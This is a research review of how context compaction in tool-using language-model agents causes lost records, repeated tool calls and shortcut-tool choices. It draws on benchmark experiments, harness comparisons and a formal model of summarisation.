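# How forgetting their earlier steps makes language-model agents repeat work and overuse shortcut tools

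## How a tool-using agent works and what counts as a wasted call

A language-model agent is a program that gives a language model a task and a set of tools, such as a file reader or a search command, and lets the model call the tools one after another until it reaches an answer. Agents repair software, search the web and answer questions using company data. The model's only record of its earlier steps in a task is the text in its input. In long tasks, part of that text is often missing, and the agent may then repeat work.

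*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had to repair a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, which in one mode factored (x − 1)(y − 1) as just x − 1. The agent spent 22 steps on the diagnosis. In steps 14 and 15 it searched the source code, opened the file `densetools.py` and found the helper function it needed, `dmp_diff_in`. It had not yet edited anything when the researchers replaced the record of all 22 steps with a summary about a tenth as long. One version of the summary, by ByteDance's model Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro, explained the bug correctly but left out the helper. The agent had eight steps left, as many as the original run had needed from that point. It searched `densetools.py` again in the fourth step and read `dmp_diff_in` again in the fifth, and by the end of the eighth it had changed only one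 import line. When the same agent instead received a summary by the model GLM 5.2, which named the helper in one clause, it wrote the fix in its second step and passed the tests.

The researchers tested the agent on this bug with summaries written by twelve models. The agent failed with all four summaries that left out the helper, and succeeded with only four of the eight that named it.

### The loop and its two histories

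The program around the model, usually called the harness, runs a loop. It sends the model the user's instruction and a description of the tools. The model replies with an action, which is a tool's name and arguments. The harness executes the call and receives an observation, such as the text of a file or an error message. It then adds the action and the observation to the record and sends the longer record to the model, which replies with the next action. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final answer or the step limit. *ContextRender* (2026) describes such tasks as taking tens to hundreds of model calls and tool interactions.

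The harness has to send the record with every call because the model does not keep it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) explains that a language model on its own has no persistent state, so any earlier message that should influence a reply must go into the prompt.

There are therefore two histories to keep apart, and Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, give them separate symbols. The full history before step $t$ starts with the instruction $u$ and continues with one pair for every step so far, an action $a_i$ and the observation $o_i$ that came back:

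$$h_t = \big(u,\ (a_1, o_1),\ (a_2, o_2),\ \ldots,\ (a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})\big).$$ The visible context $z_t$ is the text that the model actually receives. The model draws its next action from $z_t$ alone:

$$a_t \sim \mathcal{M}(\cdot \mid z_t).$$

As long as the harness passes everything on, $z_t = h_t$ and the distinction does no work.

Models read text in tokens, pieces of roughly four characters of English, and each model accepts only a limited number of them per call, called its context window, so a long history may not fit. *Context as an Environment* (2026) notes that the complete session can be stored on disk, but each call includes only a working view that fits the window. According to *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026), the usual harness sends the whole history until it exceeds the token budget, then has to cut, mask or summarise older parts. Replacing older history with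 something shorter is called compaction. Afterwards, as Min and colleagues stress, the shortened text is the agent's only record, and the next compaction starts from it too.

Developers often compact well before the window is full, because long histories are expensive. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens and the harness resends the whole history every time. After 50 steps the history is 50,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 1.2 million tokens of history in total, because the early steps were resent dozens of times. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes the same effect, in which each step's output adds to the input for the next.

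The agent can also look for lost information in its environment. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) observes that when progress persists in files, an agent can recover almost everything it needs by rereading them. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen and colleagues tested this on coding tasks by giving an agent no history and a repository from three quarters of the way through a successful run. The agent solved 71.9% of the tasks, compared with 15.6% when it started from the untouched repository. But an agent can consult the environment only by calling a tool, so each recovery requires another call. The SymPy agent had made no edits, so it had none to recover information from.

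### Atomic and shortcut tools

Tools differ in how much they do per call. An atomic tool performs one small operation. For example, `read_file` takes a path and returns the file's contents. A shortcut tool runs several atomic operations in one call. *CIPO* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that lists a directory, selects a file and reads it.

Papers use different names for shortcut tools. Li and colleagues call them skills. *AgentSM* (Biswal, Lei and colleagues, 2026), whose agent writes database queries, combines tools that often follow one another into "composite tools". In *MAS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, a shortcut lets the agent bypass steps in the graphical interface.

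A shortcut tool combines several calls into one step, which keeps their intermediate results out of the agent's history. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *HyperTool* that a chain of $k$ dependent atomic calls shows the model $k$ separate steps, while a single block of code that makes the same calls shows it one. For example, to find the distance between two places, an agent must turn each place name into coordinates and then compute the distance. With the single block, the model never sees the coordinates, and it does not need them to answer the question. It does need to see other intermediate results, such as one that could change the plan or that reveals an unfamiliar data format.

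So whether a shortcut or an atomic tool is the better choice depends on the situation. In a pilot analysis, Li and colleagues compared the two at points where an agent could have used either. The shortcut did better at 37% of these points and the atomic tool at 21%. At the rest, the choice made little difference.

### When a call is wasted

A call is wasted if a choice that used fewer resources, including no call at all, would have served the task equally well given the full history $h_t$. The standard has to be $h_t$ rather than $z_t$ because a call can be sensible given what the agent remembers and still be wasted. The SymPy agent's summary left out the helper function, so the agent was right to look for it again, but the omission still wasted four steps. An agent may also repeat a call when the earlier result is still in $z_t$. The two cases look the same in a log of calls alone, but a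 better summary could help only with the first.

Many repeated calls are not wasteful in either sense. The world may have changed since the last call, so an agent should rerun the same test after every edit, as a programmer does. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to count clusters of online servers on a grid, with one tool to find an unvisited server and another to mark a server as visited. The agent should have searched again only after marking a server, but it ran the same search three times without marking anything and got the same coordinates each time. Before any training against such loops, 29.9% of the repeated calls by Qwen3-8B, the small open model in the paper's main experiments, returned new information.

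Failures can also be temporary. *Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha, 2026) reports one coding run in which the agent's first two calls to a memory store timed out because of a server bug, but later calls went through. An agent that never retried would have given up on a working tool.

It is harder to judge when checking a result is wasteful, because one check may be prudent but a tenth is not. Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Context, Different Agents*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a question about the market value of mining firms, which it normally answered in five to seven calls. With compaction switched on, it recorded the same answer by the ninth call and then kept "verifying" it for about 300 more actions. Under compaction, 81% of the repeats by GPT-5.5 and its predecessor GPT-5.4 re-checked a value that was still in the agent's memory, so forgetting, at least in the sense of a missing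 record, cannot explain those repeats.

Researchers count waste in several ways, and the choice affects what they find. The strictest count includes only exact repeats. In *DeLoop*, Chen and colleagues call a step a looping action if its tool, arguments and observation all match those of an earlier step, so a repeated call that returns something new does not count. A program can apply this rule without human judgement, but the rule counts a reasonable retry as a loop if it times out with the same error message. It would also have missed the rediscovery in SymPy, because the agent's second search used a slightly different pattern and its second read covered a different range of lines.

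Counting re-reads, meaning every time an agent opens a file it has already opened in the episode, catches cases like that one. The count also includes a good deal of normal work, since an agent may need another part of a long file or need to check its own edit. *CliffCompaction* (2026) counted 10.90 re-reads in an average coding run of 36.71 steps while the agent still had its full history in view. A high count is therefore weak evidence of forgetting unless one knows what happened between the two readings. Saha checked this in nine coding sessions and found that 24 of 61 re-reads (39%) fetched content the agent had first read before a compaction. Compaction can have caused at most those 24, which used about 78,000 tokens. Three sessions produced 55 of the 61 re-reads, so the percentage could easily be different in another sample.

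A call to an unnecessarily large tool may not repeat anything, so comparing it with earlier calls won't reveal the mistake. For example, an agent opening a report needs a tool that first lists the whole directory only if it doesn't already know the report's path. To tell whether the larger tool was a mistake, we need to know what would have happened with the smaller one. Li and colleagues find this out during training by returning to the same point in an episode, substituting the other tool and letting the agent finish.

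### Measures of efficiency

The basic measure is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task. The other measures describe the resources used in each attempt.

- **Steps** are the actions in an episode. Some papers count the model's turns instead, and one turn can contain several tool calls: Saha's agents without memory tools averaged 137.3 calls in 106.3 turns.
- **Tokens** measure the text that the model reads and writes. Here the accounting differs. In *DeLoop*, Chen and colleagues count each observation and each model output once, whereas a provider's meter runs every time the harness resends them.
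- **Money** is the price of the episode in dollars. It does not simply follow the size of the prompt. With the form of compaction that Sourati and colleagues tested, prompts stayed small but the cost per task rose to between 1.2 and 1.8 times the original, because the agent rewrote its memory after every step and output tokens are the expensive ones.
- **Loop rate** is the share of episodes with at least one looping action. An episode with one such action weighs as much as an episode with twenty, and a long episode has more opportunities to contain one.

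Yang and colleagues approximate the cost of an agent's run as

$$\text{Cost} \approx \alpha N_{\text{tok}} + \mathbb{I}_{\text{tool}}\,C_{\text{tool}} + \mathbb{I}_{\text{mem}}\,C_{\text{mem}} + \mathbb{I}_{\text{retry}}\,C_{\text{retry}},$$

where $N_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens that the model generates, $\alpha$ the price of one token, and each $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the agent uses tools, memory or retries and 0 otherwise. A wasted call can add to several of these terms at once. They also insist that low cost counts as efficiency only if the quality of the work holds up, which is reasonable, since an agent that gives up at once is very cheap. That leaves two fair comparisons: success at the same budget, or cost at the same level of success.

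The budget also determines how waste shows up. *CompAct-Bench* allows an agent only as many steps after compaction as the original successful run took, so wasted calls show up as failed tasks. GPT-5.5 had a far looser limit in the mining question, where its 300 superfluous actions added to the cost of the run.

### Two claims about forgetting

In the simplest sense, an agent forgets a step when the record of that step drops out of $z_t$. The first claim is that losing this record makes the agent more likely to repeat the call. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen and colleagues found that, among failed runs, agents redid finished work more often when the summary had omitted something critical, by 18.2 percentage points. This correlation fits the claim but could also have other causes, such as harder tasks that produce both worse summaries and more repetition. *DeLoop* tests the claim directly by deleting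 the record of one call and observing what the agent does next.

The second claim is that forgetting leads agents to favour shortcut tools. An agent that has lost the path of a file has a reason to list the directory and read the file in one call, and it might keep doing so even when `read_file` would be enough. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker. The experiments on forgetting count repeated calls but don't measure the size of the tools agents choose, while Li and colleagues compare tools of different sizes with the agent's history held constant.

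## How the record of earlier steps gets lost

A harness can shorten an agent's history by keeping only the recent turns, by replacing old tool outputs with placeholders, or by having a model write a summary. The methods differ in what they lose and in whether the agent can notice the loss.

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, give the example of a coding agent that has to fix a `TypeError` in `main.py`. It reads the file, patches line 42 and runs the tests, and the long test output pushes the history past its limit. With some invented detail and two more steps, the history looks like this:

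1. The agent reads `main.py` and receives the text of the file.
2. It patches line 42 and receives a confirmation.
3. It runs the tests and receives several hundred lines of output. One test of `config.py` fails.
4. It reads `config.py` and notices that the program stores `timeout` as text instead of a number.
5. It searches for `timeout` and finds it in three other files.

### Keeping only recent turns

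The simplest method keeps the user's instruction and the last few steps. If the harness keeps steps 4 and 5, the agent still has the exact text of `config.py` and the search results, but no record of the patch or the test run. Its instruction is still to fix the error in `main.py`, so it will probably open that file again. Unless the harness adds a note, nothing shows where steps were removed.

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, tested this method on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. With the full history, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna solved 84.1% of the tasks and took 12.1 steps on average. With only the first message and the most recent history, it solved 53.2% and took 30.0 steps. Performance on easy tasks hardly dropped, presumably because their histories were short enough to need little cutting. On hard tasks, the success rate fell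 from 69.8% to 18.5% and the average number of steps rose from 14.4 to 42.8.

### Replacing old outputs with stubs

A stub is a short marker that replaces an old observation, while the action stays in the record. The agent can see that the output is missing, but it can often recover it only by repeating the call. In the example, the agent would still see that it read `main.py`, patched line 42 and ran the tests. Unless it had mentioned in its own text which test failed, it would have to run the tests again to find out.

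This trade-off seems worthwhile in software repair. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found in *The Complexity Trap* that stubs halved the cost of running an agent compared with keeping everything. The agent solved as many tasks as it did with model-written summaries, and sometimes slightly more.

### Writing a summary

A summary of the five steps might read, "Fixed the TypeError on line 42 of main.py. One test still fails because config.py stores timeout as text. Next: convert it to a number." This covers most of the work but leaves out the three other files that use `timeout`, and the agent has no sign that it ever searched for them. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that errors in a summary can't be detected from the summary alone.

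A model can sometimes recognise that it has lost information when someone asks about it. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), researchers gave Claude 2,000 facts about drugs, compressed them into a summary 36.7 times shorter and asked about 20 of them. Claude answered 40% correctly and reported the other 60% as lost. But nobody asks an agent working on `config.py` about the search missing from its record.

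Summaries can also add false information to the record. Min and Chen examined 667 summaries written with the compaction prompt of OpenClaw, a widely used agent system. A separate model checked whether each entry had a source in a tool output or the previous summary, and found none for 17.9% of all entries and 67.7% of the open to-dos. These figures are upper bounds, because the checking model was strict and a plan can be sensible without a source. Still, in 29 of the 35 failed runs they analysed, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific summary entry, and only four of those entries had support. In one case, a user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had asked for. The summary reduced this to sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title on it.

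### Why repeated summarising is harder

The summariser has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need. *KVMem* (2026) gives a short argument for why no choice is safe. If $C(H)$ is the summary of a history $H$, there can be two different histories with

$$C(H_1) = C(H_2), \qquad H_1 \neq H_2.$$

In the example, a search that found three files and one that found none could both lead to the three sentences above. When a later question depends on such a difference, the agent cannot answer it from the summary.

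For some tasks, a summary of fixed size is certain to lose information. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tosses coins with a tool, where the summary must eventually leave out some of the outcomes. However, the paper's experiments led to the conclusion that agents can complete long tasks without the entire history in view. Losing part of the history causes problems only if the agent turns out to need that part.

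With several compactions, the problem repeats itself. Min and Chen write the summary at compaction boundary $t$ as

$$M_t = \mathcal{C}(P, M_{t-1}, H_t, R_t),$$

where $P$ is the instruction, $M_{t-1}$ the previous summary, $H_t$ the steps since then and $R_t$ the latest step, which the harness keeps word for word. A detail from the beginning of the episode has to survive every summary in turn, and each time it competes with newer material. If each summary independently kept a given detail with a probability of 80%, the detail would survive five summaries only about a third of the time.

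*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) measured such a decline in conversations that a summariser compacted three times, each time to about a sixth of their length. After the third compaction, recall of facts about particular events was 31.5%. If facts had disappeared as quickly as text, fewer than one in 200 would have remained, so the summariser kept a larger share of the facts than of the text, but it still lost most of them.

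The loss can also be abrupt. Saha showed a coding agent ten invented facts, such as a rollback deadline, in a file that he then deleted. In the run without reminders from a separate memory store, 106 of 108 summaries contained none of the facts. The other two contained all ten, because one of the agent's searches had accidentally brought them back, and the next round of summarising removed them again. Facts that appear together can evidently disappear together, so a calculation that assumes each fact is lost independently is too simple.

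Min and Chen found that only 20.5% of the unsupported decisions and to-dos in one summary reappeared in the next. Each summary still contained about four such entries, because the summariser kept writing new ones.

A harness could instead write each summary from the full transcript, which many harnesses keep on disk. Tirmazi and colleagues calculated that with a history of 800,000 tokens and a summary of 100,000, a fresh summary from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 at July 2026 prices and take about 26 minutes to write. The harness would need a fresh summary for every query, so deployed agents build each new summary on the previous one.

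### A formal model of compaction

Tirmazi and colleagues describe a single compaction as a game. An opponent chooses a set of items $\mathcal{X}$, such as file names or error messages. The compactor sees the items and writes a message of at most $B$ bits. A reader gets a question $q$ only after the compactor has written the message, and must answer it from the message alone.

Computer scientists already study this situation under the name of one-way communication. Alice knows $\mathcal{X}$, Bob knows $q$, and Alice may send Bob one message. The paper's main theorem is that the two problems are equivalent. The smallest budget that keeps the expected error at or below $\epsilon$ is

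$$B_{\min}(\epsilon) = \mathsf{R}^{\rightarrow}_{\epsilon}(\Pi),$$

where the right-hand side is the length of the shortest message that achieves the same error in the corresponding communication problem $\Pi$. The proof is short, because whatever writes the summary plays Alice and whatever reads it plays Bob. Known lower bounds on messages therefore apply to every summariser, however capable the model.

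In this model, writing a message can also take fewer bits than selecting items to keep. Suppose there are $n$ possible items, naming one takes $\log_2 n$ bits, and the agent must later list exactly the ones that occurred. A free-form message can do this in $n$ bits, with one yes or no per item. A compactor that can only keep or drop whole items needs $n \log_2 n$ bits in the worst case. With 1,024 possible files, the message takes 1,024 bits, while the kept items can take 10,240. The compactor must keep a different subset for every possible set of items, so that the agent can tell the sets apart. There are exactly as many subsets as sets, so it has to use every subset, including the full one. It can keep all $n$ items only when all $n$ occurred, so the worst case arises then.

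The theorem guarantees that a short message exists, but a language model may be unable to write it. Tirmazi and colleagues tested this by asking whether items belonged to a set, much as an agent must check whether it has already made a call. They gave Anthropic's compaction service, running on Claude Opus 4.8, a list of 15,000 web addresses and told it what kind of question would follow, then asked 200 yes-or-no questions per run. With the full list available, the model was wrong 2% of the time. After compaction, it did no better than guessing, with error rates between 50.5% and 55.5%.

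The summaries were only about 1,800 characters long, which explains part of the failure. Even a Bloom filter, a standard data structure for checking whether an item is on a list, would have been wrong about a third of the time at that size. The model also wasted the space on descriptions of the kinds of addresses on the list. But an agent rarely has 15,000 calls to remember, and a list of fifty file names would fit easily into most summaries.

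The theory covers one compaction and leaves repeated compaction as an open problem. It also assumes that the question does not depend on the summary. But an agent chooses its next step after reading the summary, so the information it needs may well depend on the summary's contents.

### What coding agents do

Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found seven strategies for dealing with a limited context window. AutoCodeRover keeps its history short by allowing at most 15 rounds of searching. The deliberately minimal mini-swe-agent does nothing to shorten its history and crashes when the window overflows. SWE-agent keeps the first and the last few observations and omits the rest. Cline gives the model a tool for requesting compaction of its history.

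Most harnesses that summarise do so when the window is 90–95% full, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They usually keep some text word for word and may add a notice for the agent. The table compares four of them, using the developer notes in badlogic (2025), *Context Compaction Research*, the code analysis in sam-saffron-jarvis, *Gemini CLI context compression*, and a Claude Code session of November 2026 quoted by Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*

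| Coding agent | What the harness shortens | What it keeps word for word | What the agent sees afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | Summarises the history | Up to about 20,000 tokens of recent user messages | A notice that another model wrote the summary, with advice not to duplicate its work |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Shortens large tool outputs, then summarises | The most recent messages | A notice that the summary may be out of date, and the location of the full transcript |
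| OpenCode | Replaces older tool outputs with markers, then summarises if necessary | The latest 40,000 tokens of tool output, when it only prunes | Markers in place of the old outputs |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Summarises roughly the first 70% of the history | Roughly the last 30% | The summary as a user message, followed by a ready-made reply of thanks |

Codex also warns the user that several compactions can make the model less accurate.

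Gemini CLI was the only agent in Rombaut's sample that checked its own summary. In its March 2026 version, compaction started by default when the history filled half the context window, at about 524,000 tokens. The model first wrote a snapshot with sections for the goal, constraints, files, recent actions and next step. If the history already contained a snapshot, the model had to merge everything still relevant from it into the new one. The harness then prompted the model a second time to look for omitted technical details, file paths, tool results or user constraints, and to write a better version if it found any.

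The model made this check while it could still see the old history, so it could catch obvious oversights, but it could not predict which detail would matter twenty steps later. Rombaut did not measure whether the check improved the agent's work. Google closed Gemini CLI to consumer accounts on 18 June 2026 (Google, *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*), but companies and holders of paid keys kept access (Virtualization Review, *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands*, 2026).

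### Whether notices help the agent

Woolford and Suzuki studied one session in which compaction made an agent abandon its plan. The agent ran on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, in a coding harness called Pi. The user wanted to copy text from Pi with the mouse without getting stray line breaks. After a long investigation, the agent decided to write an extension that would intercept Pi's own copy function. Compaction happened before it had written any of the extension, and afterwards it told the user that this could not be done.

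The researchers reran the session many times from the moment before the compaction. Without compaction, the agent followed its plan in all 15 runs. It followed the plan in 13 of 35 runs with Pi's default summary, and in 12 of 35 with pi-vcc, a popular extension that keeps a digest and the most recent part of the session. The researchers' own method keeps all of the agent's visible text and one line for every tool call, and adds an explanation of what is missing. With this method, the agent followed its plan in 24 of 35 runs.

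The agent had stated its decision only in its private reasoning, which Pi does not show to the summariser. In 26 of the 35 default summaries, the model stated as fact that an extension could not do what the agent had planned. Some agents then mistook this for their own finding, and one wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that there was no official way to intercept the copying. These agents accepted the claim even though Pi announces each compaction, so they could have known that they were working from a summary.

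The effect of adding more explanation was less certain. When the researchers removed the explanatory notes from their own method, the agent kept to its plan in 20 of 35 runs, compared with 24 when the notes were included, a difference that could easily be chance. But the notes did change what the agent looked up in the old transcript. Eight of 37 lookups concerned earlier designs or decisions when the notes were included, compared with none of 37 when they were removed. All these results come from a single session and a method the researchers designed themselves, so the percentages may not carry over to other work. A test on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra did point the same way, with the agent keeping to the plan in 14 of 20 runs under a variant of their method and in none of 20 under Pi's default.

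Rereading was an important part of the recovery. In the main experiment, 49 runs across the three compaction methods kept to the plan, and in 48 of them the agent reopened a source file it had read before the compaction.

### When summarising fails

A harness also needs a good fallback for when the summariser produces nothing usable. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Tencent to work in a Linux terminal by rewarding it for passing tests. Its tasks could take more than 300 tool calls. In one training campaign, the requested summary length did not match the space available, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The harness then kept only a short fragment of the history. The agents repeated finished work, the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more task attempts ran out of time.

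The campaign kept producing attempts and rewards, so the fault did not show up as a crash. This was a mishap, not a controlled experiment, and the researchers warn that longer runs can also reflect useful extra work or rewards that encourage repetition. They recommend checking what remains in the agent's memory before changing the reward, because a penalty for long runs would not have fixed the memory failure.

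### Text that stays in view but loses influence

An agent may also make little use of a record that is still in its context. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) developed replay pairing, a test of how strongly an earlier passage still affects the model. They ran Meta's Llama-3.1-70B on 80 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Before the agent's second action, they asked it for a step-by-step plan, which stayed in the history. They then replayed the same actions and observations without the request or the plan.

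Before each action, they compared the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that it computes internally from its input. With $\mathbf{h}_A$ for the history with the plan and $\mathbf{h}_B$ for the history without it, the contrast is

$$1 - \cos(\mathbf{h}_A, \mathbf{h}_B),$$

which is zero when the two states point in the same direction. Averaged over 15 layers of the model, the contrast was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second, a 4.1-fold fall. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B it fell 5.6-fold.

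This does not prove that the model forgot the plan. The agent wrote its later replies with the plan in view, and the replay included those replies, so the history meant to exclude the plan may still have contained parts of it. The two histories also differed in length. The contrast did not fall in every case, either. In Qwen3-32B with thinking mode on, it grew over the episode to about 0.13, but that result comes from only 15 tasks with longer runs, so it is not a controlled comparison with Llama.

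A small contrast is also a poor reason to delete old text. In a separate test with Llama-3.1-70B, the agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs with the full history, but in only 22.0% when it kept just the system prompt and the four most recent messages. Keeping the plan as well did not help. The agent still lacked its earlier observations and actions, and it succeeded in 20.7% of runs. Mehta and Datta no longer had the results for individual tasks, so they could not calculate margins of error, but the gap between the full and the shortened history is large.

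## Experiments on whether losing the record causes repeated calls

To detect looping actions automatically, Chen and colleagues give each step $t$ in their *DeLoop* experiments a signature made of the tool call $a_t$ and the observation $o_t$:

$$x_t = \big(\kappa(a_t),\ o_t\big).$$

The function $\kappa$ converts the call to a standard form, so that calls differing only in extra spaces or the order of arguments count as the same. Step $t$ is a looping action if $x_t$ is already in $\{x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}\}$.

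In the server-counting episode mentioned earlier, the second and third of the agent's identical searches were looping actions. The agent still had the record of the second search in view when it made the third, because the third came directly after the second and this harness always keeps the six most recent messages word for word. Forgetting may explain the second search, since the harness had compacted 13 turns before the first search and the agent did other work before the second.

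Single episodes therefore can't settle the question. Researchers have to change what the agent can see and keep everything else the same.

### Early reports of repetition

Researchers saw agents repeat themselves well before anyone isolated the cause. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 language models in eight environments. The most common failure was running out of turns or generating the same text for many turns, which the study counted as one category. This category accounted for 67.9% of the runs in which agents had to query a large database of facts, and 82.5% of the runs on lateral thinking puzzles. The harness cut long histories to about 3,500 tokens and added a note saying how many messages were missing. Because every model worked under the same limit, the results cannot show whether the cutting caused any of the repetition.

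MAST (2025) is a catalogue of failures in systems of several cooperating agents. According to *Token Coherence* (2026), it covers 14 kinds of failure and is based on 1,642 annotated runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists step repetition at 15.7% and loss of conversation history at 2.8%. Forgetting may explain more of the repetition than the 2.8% suggests, because MAST defines loss of history narrowly, as an agent going back to an earlier state of its work after its history is unexpectedly cut. If an agent repeats a search because it has lost the record of the first one, an annotator may well see only a repeated step.

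Repetition also did not clearly indicate failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found it in 71% of the successful Gemini 3 Flash runs it examined and 59% of the failed ones.

### Loop rates with and without the full history

Chen and colleagues ran their main comparison on CodeGym, which presents programming problems as tasks for a tool-using agent. One tool shows the current state, others act on it, and `Done` submits the answer. Qwen3-8B attempted 300 tasks with at most 30 turns each. When the history grew past a set limit, the harness kept the task and the six latest messages and had the same model summarise the rest. It instructed the model to include exact values, executed actions and their results.

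With the full history, 29.0% of episodes contained a looping action. This rose to 51.0% when the harness summarised at 8,192 tokens, 57.3% at 4,096 and 64.7% at 2,048.

Longer episodes explain only a small part of the increase in looping. A longer episode has more chances to contain a loop, and compaction lengthened episodes from 12.2 steps to 15.0 on average at the 4,096-token limit, but looping actions also rose from 6.6% to 24.8% of all actions. The difference remains when comparing steps at the same point in an episode. With summaries instead of the full history, looping actions rose from 6.8% to 22.3% of steps 5 to 9, and from 13.9% to 42.8% of steps 15 to 19.

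Other kinds of repetition changed much less. Repeated calls that returned something new rose from 8.9% to 10.7% of actions, and calls that nearly matched an earlier one became less common. If compaction had made the agent worse at everything, both kinds would probably have increased sharply too.

The researchers also checked whether repeated calls were still in the agent's context. With summaries at 4,096 tokens, 25.2% of episodes contained a repeat of a call that was still in the context word for word. In another 32.1%, every call that the agent repeated had already been replaced by a summary. With the full history, which keeps every record, the loop rate was 29.0%. The increase over full history therefore came from calls whose original record was gone. The next section covers the other repeats, which need a different explanation.

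Most of the other models also looped more often with summaries. The table gives loop rates on all tasks.

| Model | Harness summarises at | Loop rate, full history | Loop rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 tokens | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4,096 tokens | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 tokens | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 tokens | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1,400 tokens | 34.0% | 36.0% |
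| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 1,400 tokens | 40.0% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,400 tokens | 21.3% | 34.3% |

Llama-3.1-8B is the exception, as it looped in 44.0% of episodes when its full history was visible, and summaries made no difference. The change for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is also too small to distinguish from chance, since each Gemini figure comes from a single run of 300 tasks.

The Gemini models needed fewer steps, so the researchers lowered the limit to 1,400 tokens to trigger compaction. Many episodes still ended before the first compaction, which makes the effect hard to measure. On the 139 tasks where Gemini 3.1 Pro's episodes included a compaction, it looped in 61.9% of episodes, 1.9 times the 33.1% rate on the same tasks with its full history. The increase looks larger, at 2.9-fold, when compared with the full-history rate of 21.3% across all tasks, because the episodes that reach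 compaction are longer and contain more loops anyway. On matched tasks, the loop rate rose from 46.5% to 65.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash and from 40.8% to 47.1% for Flash-Lite.

The matched comparison may still exaggerate the effect. An agent that loops early produces a longer history, which can trigger compaction, so choosing tasks by whether compaction happened partly selects for loops. The rates in the table avoid this bias because they cover all 300 tasks, but they probably understate the effect of a compaction because they include episodes without one. Those rates show a 1.6-fold increase for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

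### Deleting the record of one call

Summarizing a history changes many things at once, including its length and style, so Chen and colleagues ran a narrower test with two versions of a history that differed only in the record of a single call.

The experiment used 300 points from Qwen3-8B's compacted episodes on 253 tasks, each just before the agent chose its next action. The researchers fixed these points before querying the model and included both episodes that later looped and episodes that did not. They made two versions of the history at each point, one with the agent's most recent completed call and its observation, and one with both deleted. The model then chose its next action eight times from each version, for a total of 2,400 choices with the record and 2,400 without it.

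The agent immediately repeated the call in 3.3% of choices when the record was present and in 48.8% when it was deleted. The sample did not contain looping episodes in their natural proportion, but correcting for this only reduces the difference from 45.5 to 44.3 percentage points. Since the researchers changed nothing else, the missing record must have caused the additional repeats.

A simple calculation shows what these probabilities would mean for a run of repeats. Suppose that the agent repeats the call with probability $p$ at every step, regardless of how often it has already done so. It then makes at least $k$ repeats in a row with probability $p^k$, and the expected number of repeats is

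$$p + p^2 + p^3 + \cdots = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The ratio of wasted calls to completed calls is $0.033/0.967 \approx 0.03$ with the record present, or about one wasted call for every thirty completed. With the record deleted, the ratio rises to $0.488/0.512 \approx 0.95$, or almost one for every completed call.

The calculation unrealistically assumes that $p$ stays constant. When the agent repeats a call, the harness adds a new record of it to the context, so $p$ should fall back to about 3.3%. The expected number of repeats is then $0.488/0.967 \approx 0.50$. The 0.95 figure would apply only if the harness deleted the record again after every repeat. The tendency to loop also changes over an episode, since the share of looping actions rises with the number of steps.

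The test also deletes a record that a real harness would normally keep. In this setup, compaction always keeps the six latest messages, so the agent does not lose its most recent call. The 48.8% therefore measures how strongly the agent depends on the record, not how often compaction removes a record that matters. The researchers also did not execute the chosen actions, so some of the repeated calls they counted might have returned something new.

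Another test used calls that the agent had actually repeated later. Chen and colleagues collected 150 points where Qwen3-8B had looped, and 80 points where an earlier call had since returned a different observation, so retrying was reasonable. They rebuilt the history at each point in six ways and again sampled eight actions from each version. The percentages show how often the agent made the call.

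| What the history contains | Points where the agent had looped | Points where a retry was reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Only the steps before the agent first made the call | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| The same steps, and a note that the agent proposed the call but did not run it | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| The same note, with the result that the call would return | 29.0% | 20.6% |
| All steps up to and including the first time the agent made the call | 4.9% | 5.6% |
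| The full history, with the record of the call further back | 16.5% | 51.7% |
| The full history without that record | 53.3% | 64.8% |

At the points where the agent had looped, deleting the record raised the rate of repeated calls from 16.5% to 53.3%. Knowing a call's result kept the agent from repeating it, and a record of having run the call worked even better, but having only planned the call did not stop the agent. Repeating a call is sensible for an agent without the record, because it needs the call and seems not to have made it.

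When a retry was reasonable, the agent often repeated the call even though it could see the full record. So the record suppresses some repetition, but the model also uses it to judge whether a call is worth repeating.

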